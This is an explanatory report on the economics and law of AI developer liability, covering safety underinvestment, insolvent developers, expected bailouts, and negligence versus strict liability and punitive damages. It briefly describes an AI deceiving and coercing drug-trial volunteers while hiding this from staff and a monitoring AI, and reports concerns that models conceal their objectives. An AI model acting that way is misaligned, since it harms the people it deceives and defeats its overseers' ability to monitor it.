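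Research costs the same however many customers benefit from it. Suppose a new safety technique costs $300 million to develop and would prevent $500 million of losses across the industry. A company that served the whole market and paid for its own accidents would develop it. Five equal companies would each save only $100 million, so none of them would develop it, even if it could keep the technique secret. Secrecy would probably fail too. As Friedman points out, one company's use of a safety tool doesn't stop another from using it, and rivals can often copy or reverse-engineer it after release. Each company therefore also has a reason to wait for another to pay for the research.

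Trout expects the shortage of investment in safety to be worst in exploratory research, such as the search for AI designs that are safe from the start. Companies have put plenty of work into refining established methods like training models on human feedback, which also improves the product. Ideas for improving capabilities leak to rivals as well, but more data and computing power improve capabilities so reliably that companies keep investing in them.

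The evidence from other industries is limited. Trout cites one study that found more spending on pollution control in industries with fewer competitors, and later work that contradicted it. The $300 million example also simplifies the theory. When customers can easily switch between similar products and can see which is safer, firms may compete so hard on safety that they spend too much on it.

Survival can matter more to a start-up than either the prize or the research budget. A young company that would lose its investors if it fell behind has less reason to worry about a lawsuit over a rare disaster, because it may not exist by the time the disaster happens. Trout described many AI developers in 2025 as start-ups that had enormous losses and were quickly using up their cash. That description no longer fits all of them. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had taken in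 $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put its computing commitments at $750 billion, far more than its cash, and noted that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic isn't about to fail, but with those commitments it can't easily afford to lose customers for long.

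Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation even if its own models weren't responsible (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). An accident at a careless developer would therefore also hurt its competitors, and a careful developer protects competitors who pay it nothing. Shared reputation gives every company some reason to be careful, but less than it would have if it alone bore the loss of trust.

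Even well-intentioned developers can release a dangerous model by mistake. Trout describes the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance of a harmful mistake grows with the number of people who could each make it. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one of them releases such a model is 5% with one developer and 40% with ten. The first to release is also likely to be the one that most underestimated the risk. The prospect of paying damages wouldn't do much to prevent an honest mistake, since the developer doesn't expect to have to pay, but sharing test results might.

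### What companies have done

Trout offers three pieces of evidence that competition has led companies to neglect catastrophic risks. Journalists have reported that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after release. OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. And in a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 70% of machine-learning researchers said that safety research should be a higher priority.

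The reports about testing are the most relevant, because they concern decisions made under deadlines. But they describe particular releases, and journalists are less likely to cover releases that go smoothly. A company that disbands a team may move some of the team's work elsewhere. The survey measured opinion rather than spending, and a researcher who wants more safety work might blame poor funding or a lack of good ideas as much as competition. When the question's examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI, about as many respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but fewer wanted it to be "much" higher. Trout takes this as a sign that respondents were most worried about catastrophic risks, which is plausible but a lot to infer from a change of examples.

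In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models and that this could conflict with its safety practices, as Mills reported in October. Anthropic also says that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic says it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because the models have become better at concealing their objectives.

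Together with Anthropic's warning that it could lose customers through delays, these statements show that the company thinks investors should know about a trade-off between safety and speed. That makes it hard to argue that the trade-off is only theoretical. However, like the liability warnings in the same document, the statements describe possibilities and don't show that Anthropic has ever released a model too early.

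A month later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. People who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, and the article doesn't give the share of employees who agreed. Their fears were mostly about what executives might do next, and the companies were still holding the models back when the article was published.

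That restraint is important evidence that the companies care about more than being first. Both had far more powerful models than the ones they were selling, and had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

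But holding a model back from customers doesn't necessarily slow a company's development. According to Nolan, Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. So a developer can keep a model off the market and still use it to build the next one. The lost sales are a real sacrifice, but the developer may lose little speed. Customers are safer in the meantime, but other people outside the company are safer only if it can control the model internally. The employees' main worry was that it might not be able to.

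Safety can also attract customers. Trout's best example is hallucination, when a model presents something false as fact. Businesses won't use an unreliable model for important work, so a developer that solved the problem would win customers from its rivals. According to Ortutay, Anthropic courts business customers by presenting itself as the responsible company. Because it has staked its reputation on this, a serious accident would probably hurt it more than it would hurt a competitor that had promised less. But customers mostly reward the safety they can see, so competition for them should improve everyday reliability well before it improves protection against rare catastrophes.

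Whether a company will accept a costly delay also depends on who decides. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and may delay, restrict or withhold it as a result. The chief executive and another senior officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the risk already posed by competitors' AI, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must both approve the assessment.

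Anthropic has good reason to be suspicious of that argument. Every release makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison, so the argument can be true for each developer and still lead all of them to a level of risk that none would have chosen. Requiring more people to approve its use makes it harder to use as an excuse, but doesn't reduce the cost of a delay. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards should work out what a 90-day delay would cost, including continuing computing bills, promises to customers and the effect on executives' pay. A company that couldn't survive the delay would have little practical power to stop a release.

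## Companies that could not pay, and companies that expect rescue

A company can't lose more than it owns, even if it has no rivals and its victims all win in court. If a court orders a developer with $30 billion to pay $100 billion, the victims go without the other $70 billion, and the developer never had a financial reason to prevent that part of the harm. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A richer company may behave in much the same way if it expects the government to pay the damages.

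### A limit on what a company can lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account. Someone who owns $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 accident as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. In Shavell's business example, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and might spend too little on running it safely.

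Limited assets can lead to too much activity as well as too little care. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 whose activity has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person expects to pay only $1,000. If the activity would gain them $2,000, they will go ahead, although the expected harm to others is far greater.

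Whether a company takes care also depends on the legal rule. In Shavell's earlier example, an accident costs 100 and has a 15% chance of happening, or a 10% chance if the company spends 3 on moderate care. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. One with assets of 50 expects to lose 7.5 if it does nothing and 8 if it takes moderate care, so it does nothing. Moderate care saves money only for companies with assets above 60. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so spending 3 frees it from liability. That is worth doing for any company with assets above 20. Shavell proved more generally that negligence can produce proper care at companies too poor for strict liability to do so. But courts have to know what proper care was, and the poorest companies still take too little.

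A company that couldn't pay damages also has little reason to insure against them. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

T. Randolph Beard added a complication in 1990. A company usually pays for precautions with money, and if an accident would bankrupt it, some of that money would have gone to its victims anyway. Suppose the company has assets *y* and spends *x* on care, and any accident takes whatever is left. Its owners keep *y − x* if there is no accident and nothing if there is one, so they maximise

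*(1 − p(x))(y − x)*,

and stop spending when −*p′(x)(y − x)* = 1 − *p(x)*. A dollar of care costs them only 1 − *p* dollars. If the chance of an accident is 40%, care is 40% cheaper than it looks, and a company with few assets might even spend too much on it. If the chance is 0.5%, the discount is half a cent on the dollar. As Shavell noted, the effect matters less the rarer the accident, so it does little to offset the judgment-proof problem for catastrophes.

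Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, found that the effect of possible insolvency on a company's precautions depends on whether those precautions make an accident less likely or less harmful. A company with $50 billion would benefit from halving the chance of a $500 billion disaster, but not from reducing the damage to $200 billion, because it would lose its entire $50 billion either way. A developer in that position has some reason to test a model before release, but much less reason to prepare to contain a disaster once it has begun.

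When a company goes bankrupt, its owners also lose its future profits. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this loss gives companies a reason to avoid bankruptcy. A company threatened mainly by lawsuits may then take more care than is efficient. But if the main threat is weak sales, it may take even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take, because spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely. For a young company whose investors value it at many times its current assets, future profits may be most of what it has to lose.

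### When Texas made oil producers insure

The best evidence on companies that can't pay comes from small oil and gas producers. Producers are supposed to seal, or "plug", a well when it stops producing, to keep it from leaking methane or polluting groundwater. This typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of research by Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman. Around 2000, four-fifths of Texas producers had yearly revenue below about $1 million, so plugging a few old wells could cost a producer more than it owned. If it went bankrupt, the state became responsible for its unplugged wells, known as "orphan" wells.

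In June 2001 Texas passed a law that made producers buy private cover for environmental costs beyond their own assets. Insurers based the price on a producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the law's effects by comparing producers that already had cover with similar ones that didn't yet need it. He could do this because each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when to comply.

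Many small producers left the industry when the rule began to apply to them. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, shows the share of producers already active before 1997 that left each year.

| Size of producer | Year before the rule | Year it took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
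| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All producers | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Among the smallest 80% of producers, output fell by about 5% when they became subject to the rule. In other years, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, since good wells sold quickly. Some expensive production ended altogether, and Boomhower suggests that this production may have cost society more than it was worth.

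Environmental harm fell sharply after the rule. The number of wells that companies leaving the industry abandoned for the state to deal with fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The evidence on departures is the most convincing, because departures rose in the year the rule took effect and mostly among the companies with the least to lose. Compared with Louisiana, which had no such change, the rule still raised the share of producers leaving by 7.5 percentage points. The evidence on blowouts is weaker, because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies and had to use statewide totals from before and after the law. The fall in blowouts also shrinks to 51% when measured against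 Louisiana.

Violations fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, as the judgment-proof theory predicts. But the drillers with the worst records also left, so the fall doesn't measure how much the remaining companies improved. The law also made small producers pay for risks they had been leaving to the state, and it let insurers turn away dangerous customers. The study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

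The rule also did not solve the problem permanently. By 2026 Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, and over 159,000 inactive wells that could become orphaned, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026).

One reason may be that wells tend to move to companies that can't pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed hands in a typical year, and the less valuable ones usually went to a smaller company. Five years after a sale, non-producing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than those that had stayed with the same operator. Small operators may have lower costs and keep old wells producing for longer, and the wells they bought were more likely to remain in production. But a large company can also use a sale to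 leave the clean-up to a buyer that will go bankrupt before doing it.

Economists had already looked for this kind of avoidance in other industries. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied dangers such as workplace diseases that appear many years after exposure. A company facing such claims can pass the dangerous work to a small separate firm, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. In a book chapter of the same title, Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to a faster rate of entry by small corporations into risky industries.

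That evidence is less direct than the Texas study. After liability rises, small companies can enter an industry for ordinary market reasons, even if all of them could pay damages. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of toxic releases under American state clean-up laws, found a more mixed pattern. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number had not necessarily grown.

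A large AI company could try something similar by licensing its model to start-ups and leaving the riskiest products to them. How well this worked would depend on whether victims could still sue the company that built the model.

### Could an AI developer pay?

Scholars disagree about how much insolvency matters at frontier developers. Gabriel Weil treated it as the main reason these companies would take too little care, as did Trout in earlier papers. Friedman also ranks it first, ahead of the race between developers and the slow pace of regulation.

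Trout changed position in December 2025, after asking whether each company could pay $20 billion. Trout chose that amount because it is about the most that commercial insurers cover for one company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions, so all four could have paid. Many start-ups couldn't have, because their value lay mostly in algorithms, reputation and staff. A court can't easily turn any of these into money for victims, and employers in California can't stop their staff from joining a competitor.

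Trout thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's ability to pay for a disaster depended on whether investors would put in more money afterward. xAI seemed more likely to be able to pay, partly because of its expensive chips and partly because Elon Musk backed it. The chips are the better reason, because shareholders don't owe a company's debts, and Musk's fortune would reach the victims only if he chose to invest more.

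Trout concluded that insolvency was a real problem for the start-ups but not the industry's main one. Trout also expects that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is an untested intuition, but a reasonable one about founders who believe they are deciding the future of humanity.

However, Trout's figure comes from the limits of insurance, and a disaster could cost much more. Friedman points out that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. So Trout and Friedman may disagree less about the companies than about which disasters to plan for.

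Anthropic's finances have also changed a great deal. Trout put its yearly revenue at about $2 billion in mid-2025. In the first half of 2026 alone, revenue was $16.3 billion, EconoTimes reported from the company's prospectus. The company's net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months doesn't mean it was unable to pay, because it took in more cash than it spent over the same period and by October had the $131 billion on hand that Mowshowitz reported.

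| Damages owed | Anthropic (October 2026) | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft (mid-2025) | OpenAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | Could pay with 15% of its cash | Could pay | Would probably need new investors |
| $200bn | $69bn short, unless it raised more | Could probably pay, at the cost of much of its net assets | Two-thirds of the company's value |
| $1tn | Cash would cover 13% | More than its net assets | More than three times the company's value |

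The OpenAI column uses a valuation of $300 billion from March 2025, when the company expected to lose as much as $14 billion in 2026. A year of growth changed whether Anthropic could pay a $20 billion judgment, and may have done the same for OpenAI. The four large companies each had a stock-market value in the low trillions, so they could try to raise $1 trillion by selling shares. But their share prices would fall as soon as investors heard about the judgment.

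Anthropic's $131 billion also overstates what victims could collect. The company has promised to spend several times that sum on computing, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would have claims too. Suppose victims were owed $200 billion, suppliers had valid claims for $100 billion, and only the $131 billion in cash remained. If everyone received the same share of what they were owed, victims would get about 44 cents on the dollar, or $87 billion.

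Under the invented care curve from earlier, the problem grows quickly with the size of the loss. A developer with $131 billion to lose will spend $828 million a year on care and run a 0.38% yearly risk, whether the possible damage is $200 billion or $1 trillion, because it can't lose more than it has. For a $200 billion loss, the best choice is to spend $1,040 million and run a 0.25% risk, so the developer's underspending costs society only about $50 million a year. For a $1 trillion loss, the best choice is to spend $1,844 million and run a 0.05% risk, and the underspending costs society about $2.3 billion a year.

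Trout's conclusion about a $20 billion judgment now holds more firmly for Anthropic than it did in 2025, but Friedman's concern about a $1 trillion judgment still applies to every developer. For smaller developers, even $20 billion remains a problem. In 2025 investors valued the French developer Mistral at about $6 billion, so a $20 billion judgment would have been more than three times what its owners could lose.

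The people who run a developer also have reasons besides money to avoid such a disaster. They would live through it themselves, and many say they joined the industry to prevent one. These motives stay just as strong when a company runs out of assets, but larger damages awards don't strengthen them.

### Expecting the government to step in

Charity hazard is the temptation to take less care because the government is likely to help after a disaster. Governments find it hard to convince companies that they won't help, because once a disaster has happened, abandoning victims or letting an essential industry collapse would be worse than helping. A company can therefore be influenced by the expectation of help even if no official has offered it.

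Trout sets two conditions for a government rescue of frontier AI companies. A disaster would have to be large enough to force an emergency response, and the government would have to consider the industry too important to lose. Trout thinks the possibility of AI-assisted weapons or attacks on infrastructure already meets the first condition. The second looks increasingly likely to be met, because administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital to national security and the economy.

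Several things could make a developer too important to fail. Hospitals, banks and government agencies might depend on its models and be unable to switch quickly. Its lenders and suppliers might be in danger if it stopped paying them, which is more plausible when a single company has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing. Friedman also suggests that a developer might fail when it was close to a breakthrough in safety, or that a less careful company or a foreign rival might buy its technology and hire its staff. These are all reasons to keep the models and research going, but a government could do that without protecting the shareholders. When the United States rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company in return.

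The effect of a rescue also depends on what the government is rescuing the company from. Suppose a developer borrows $40 billion to build data centres, and lenders see a 5% chance each year of losing it all. They will charge about $2 billion a year for that risk. If the government guarantees the loan, that charge disappears, and the developer may build data centres that were never worth their cost. Its lenders also no longer have a reason to check whether the plan makes sense. This moral hazard over debts mainly affects the activity level.

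Such a guarantee doesn't reduce what the company would owe people it injured. It might even help them, since a company that survives a bad investment still has money to pay damages and future profits to protect.

Expecting rescue from damages directly reduces a developer's care. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the government would pay all of a $100 billion judgment, its expected exposure falls to $50 billion. On the invented curve, it halves its care and doubles the risk. The government could have the same effect without a direct bailout, by passing a law that limits the claims or by awarding the company generous contracts while it recovers.

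Government help for victims need not weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm. If the government pays victims and then recovers the money from the developer, the developer has as much to lose as before. Trout looked briefly at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 and found that the government had given the companies responsible little charity, although they had relied on its emergency services and funds. If a company with $131 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, taxpayers could pay the other $869 billion without weakening its incentives any further, because the company could never have paid that part. The help would weaken them if it also let the company keep its $131 billion.

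These two kinds of rescue became confused in November 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee could help finance the chips the company needed, and called it a "backstop". Within hours, she said that OpenAI wasn't seeking one. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

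That exchange was about debts. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen released the same week, Altman had also said the government ends up as the insurer of last resort for anything big enough. He later explained that he meant catastrophes, such as a criminal using AI to attack critical infrastructure, and added that the government shouldn't write insurance policies for AI companies.

Sacks's argument is good if a single developer fails because it spent too much. Its customers could move to a competitor, and somebody else could use its data centres. The argument is weaker if a crash in AI investment hits every developer at once. It also doesn't address damages, because competitors can replace a developer's products but have no duty to compensate its victims. A statement by one adviser also doesn't bind a later government in an emergency.

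Anthropic's prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, EconoTimes reported. That warning gives investors a reason to expect the government to become involved, because victims would have nobody else to turn to if neither the company nor its insurers could pay.

Governments have tried to limit charity hazard by promising help explicitly and charging for it, as with American deposit insurance and terrorism insurance, but with mixed success. Shavell notes that when the price of deposit insurance doesn't rise with a bank's risk, banks have a reason to make riskier loans, which is one argument for making them hold more capital. The terrorism programme charges only after a loss, at almost flat rates, and Trout cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful than similar programmes in other countries.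 But capping private insurers' losses also led them to offer more cover, so an explicit promise can leave taxpayers with less to pay than a vague expectation of help.

A disaster could also turn the public against AI companies, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power, and Trout argues that a backlash makes a bailout less likely. That must be partly right, but a backlash and a bailout can happen together. In response to the 2008 financial crisis, the United States rescued its largest banks and also regulated them more strictly. A developer that expected the same treatment would have less reason to fear the losses from a disaster but would still have reason to fear stricter regulation.

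## Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages as incentives

Negligence makes a developer pay for the losses it causes others only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay even if it was careful. In the standard model of accidents, either rule can lead a company to take the right amount of care, but only strict liability also discourages it from doing too much of a dangerous activity.

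### How each rule works

Under strict liability, a company pays for its precautions and for every accident, so it bears the same costs as society. It therefore minimises *x + p(x)H* and chooses the level of care that is best for society. The hypothetical developer whose system could cause $100 billion of harm would spend $693 million a year on precautions.

A negligence rule gets the same result by setting a threshold. Suppose courts treat spending $693 million a year as reasonable care. A developer that spends this much owes nothing after an accident, so its total cost is $693 million, and the public bears the remaining $500 million of expected harm. If it spends only $600 million, it must pay for any accident, and its expected cost rises to about $1.2 billion. It has no reason to spend more than the threshold. Because falling just short is so expensive, even a developer with only about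 $37 billion to lose would take full care, which it wouldn't do under strict liability.

Negligence also works better when several companies contribute to an accident. Suppose a model's developer and the business that deploys it would each pay $50 billion of the $100 billion under strict liability. That is too little to make either take proper care. Under negligence, as Shavell showed, a company that is careless while the other is careful pays for everything, so both take proper care. Strict liability does just as well if the two companies can plan their precautions together.

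Strict liability makes the developer pay for the $500 million of expected harm that remains after it has taken proper care. This removes a careful developer's incentive to release systems that cost society more than they are worth.

A company that sells to the public passes this cost on. Shavell's 1980 article uses the example of taxis. If careful drivers owe nothing for the pedestrians they still hit, fares don't include the cost of those accidents and people take too many rides. If the AI system had 10 million subscribers, strict liability would add about $50 a year to each subscription, and subscribers who valued the system at less than its full cost would cancel.

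Courts could in theory correct this under negligence law by asking whether the activity was worth doing at all, but they rarely do. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explained this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was necessary or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer tested its model properly, but probably not whether it should have built a different type of AI.

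Under strict liability, full compensation can make victims such as the clinic less careful. Courts can reduce this problem by rejecting claims from careless victims, but even careful victims may expose themselves to the risk too often. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can give injurers and victims the right incentives for both care and activity. Strict liability is better when the injurer's activity matters more than the victim's. That is usually so when AI harms bystanders, who can do little to avoid exposure to frontier models. It is less clear when the victim is a business that decides how many tasks to give an AI agent.

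### What a court would have to know

Under strict liability, a court has to establish what caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, it also has to work out how much care the company should have taken and how much it took.

If courts misjudge the right standard of care, they change how much developers spend on safety. If courts set reasonable care at $347 million because every developer spends that much, the developer will spend the same, run a 1% risk and owe nothing. If they set it at $1 billion, the developer will spend that, because being negligent would cost it at least $1,193 million. Companies that can't predict how a court will judge them often take extra care. But they have no reason to improve precautions that courts can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. For a developer, it might be how closely engineers read safety test results.

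The standard of care is especially hard to set for frontier models. A victim usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and Weil points out that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. The victim's case would be easier if most developers took a particular precaution and the defendant didn't.

Published standards could help too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, could already carry legal weight, because American courts ask what was reasonable and not just what was common. That should make it harder for a developer to excuse carelessness by pointing out that the rest of the industry is just as careless. Still, a published standard mostly contains precautions that are already known. A developer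 that meets it has little reason to look for better ones, whereas under strict liability any discovery that prevents accidents saves the developer money.

The literature has mostly been hostile to negligence as the main basis for AI liability, but the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan gives it a qualified defence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet Ramakrishnan also calls liability in general "actively perverse" in some respects, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. A developer that finds a danger also creates evidence for anyone who later sues. A company could respond by not looking for dangers, unless a regulator or an independent tester looked for them.

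Product liability combines strict liability and negligence, although lawyers often call it strict. If a product leaves the factory different from its design, the maker pays for the resulting harm however good its quality control was. Weil's AI equivalent, which is unlikely to be the main danger, is a developer accidentally shipping a model with the wrong weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the design itself is unsafe, victims usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, which is much like proving negligence. They can also sue over missing warnings, but a warning to the user does little to protect a bystander. Product liability applies only to commercial sellers, so it wouldn't cover a model that a developer used only inside the company.

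### Weil's argument for strict liability and punitive damages

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from the externality that frontier models create. Weil would tax the harm from climate change, because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to one company's emissions. With AI, however, two models of the same size can pose very different levels of danger, which makes a tax hard to set, and victims can often trace an injury to a particular model.

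Weil then argues that some of this risk remains even when developers take reasonable care. Courts should therefore treat training and deploying models with unpredictable capabilities as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. This legal category already makes people strictly liable for harm from blasting with dynamite or from keeping a tiger, the two examples in Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*

American courts generally treat an activity as abnormally dangerous, and therefore subject to strict liability, only if it is uncommon as well as highly dangerous. Only a few companies train frontier models, so training probably qualifies as uncommon, but using them is already common. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell argued that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because a common activity can be just as dangerous and usually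 does more harm in total. Weil thinks judges could extend the category to AI without changing the law much, but doesn't expect them to, because they haven't so far regarded any software development as abnormally dangerous.

Weil believes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters that are too large for any company or insurer to pay for, or that no court would survive. If so, developers would not pay for most of that harm even under strict liability. To make them take such disasters into account, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

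Weil's example is an AI system that has to recruit volunteers for a risky drug trial. It can't find enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. Volunteers fall ill and sue. The system's dishonesty has been exposed after hurting perhaps a hundred people, but its developer couldn't have been sure beforehand that the harm would stop there.

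Weil's proposal extends an older argument for punitive damages, which Polinsky and Shavell set out in 1998. If a company that dumps waste at night gets caught only a quarter of the time, courts should charge it four times the harm when it is caught, so that it expects to pay the full cost on average. This argument deals with harm that has already happened, where the injurer sometimes escapes liability. Weil applies the same arithmetic to a disaster that hasn't happened and whose victims could never collect damages if it did.

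### How large the award would be

Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1% chance of an accident for which the developer could compensate the victims, and a separate 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion disaster for which it couldn't. The disaster's expected cost is 0.01% of $1 trillion, or $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for the smaller accident, since a 1% chance of paying $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million.

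The award has to change with the developer's precautions. The table shows three possible ones.

| Precaution | Chance of accident | Chance of disaster | Added award per accident | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% | $10bn | $100m |
| Halves both risks | 0.5% | 0.005% | $10bn | $50m |
| Halves accidents only | 0.5% | 0.01% | $20bn | $100m |
| Halves disasters only | 1% | 0.005% | $5bn | $50m |

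The developer saves $50 million whenever it halves the chance of disaster, and saves nothing on punitive damages by preventing only small accidents. If juries always awarded $10 billion, the developer would have the wrong incentives, because it would save $50 million by preventing small accidents even if the disaster remained just as likely, and nothing by preventing only the disaster.

Weil's formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), also divides the money between different accidents. A plaintiff's punitive award is

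*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub>/C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub>/E<sub>A</sub>)*.

*N* is the expected harm for which no one could collect damages, *C<sub>P</sub>* is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. The elasticity *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how much preventing the plaintiff's type of injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

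For example, suppose a model is expected to cause $1 million of harm by deceiving people and $1 million through billing errors. Reducing the deception would reduce the risk of disaster by the same proportion, so deception has an elasticity of 1. Reducing billing errors would not affect that risk, so they have an elasticity of 0, and the average is 0.5. If *N* is $100 million, victims of deception receive $100 in punitive damages for every dollar of compensation, and victims of billing errors receive none.

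Weil's drug trial example does not adjust punitive damages for the chance that the trial would go wrong. In the example, 100 volunteers each suffer $100,000 of harm, and a jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $2 billion, so Weil gives each volunteer $20 million in punitive damages. But if the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong, the developer expected to pay just $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The jury would have to award $20 billion in total to make the developer expect to pay the full amount.

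The formula gives the right answer if *C<sub>T</sub>* means the harm expected before deployment. However, Weil also describes estimating *C<sub>T</sub>* as working out how much harm the system "has actually done", and that definition would make the award too small whenever the accident was unlikely. In the $10 billion example, the award would be $100 million and the expected payment only $1 million.

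### Criminals and proof of cause

Many of the worst possibilities involve someone deliberately misusing a model. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable even if terrorists modified a freely downloadable model and used it to build a bioweapon. In the original paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil asks courts to take a broad view of which harms a developer should foresee.

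Even if a court takes a broad view of foreseeability, victims must still prove that the model made a difference. Courts normally require this to be more likely than not. Suppose criminals who use a model carry out 100 cyberattacks costing $4 million each, and each attack would have had a 30% chance of failing without the model. No victim could meet the test, even though the model was probably responsible for about 30 attacks and $120 million of harm. Courts could instead make the developer pay 30% of every loss, or $1.2 million an attack, which also comes to $120 million. Shavell calls this proportional liability, and courts have sometimes done something similar when victims couldn't tell which company's product had injured them. But a court would need a good estimate of that probability, and victims would need to know that the attacker had used the model.

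Liability covers only part of the harm from racing between developers, because some effects are too indirect for any court to trace. If one developer publishes a model that helps its competitors catch up, the leading company may hurry and have an accident. Weil accepts that the developer that published the model could not plausibly be liable for that accident.

### Proving a disaster that never happened

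A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. If it chose 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the award would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion.

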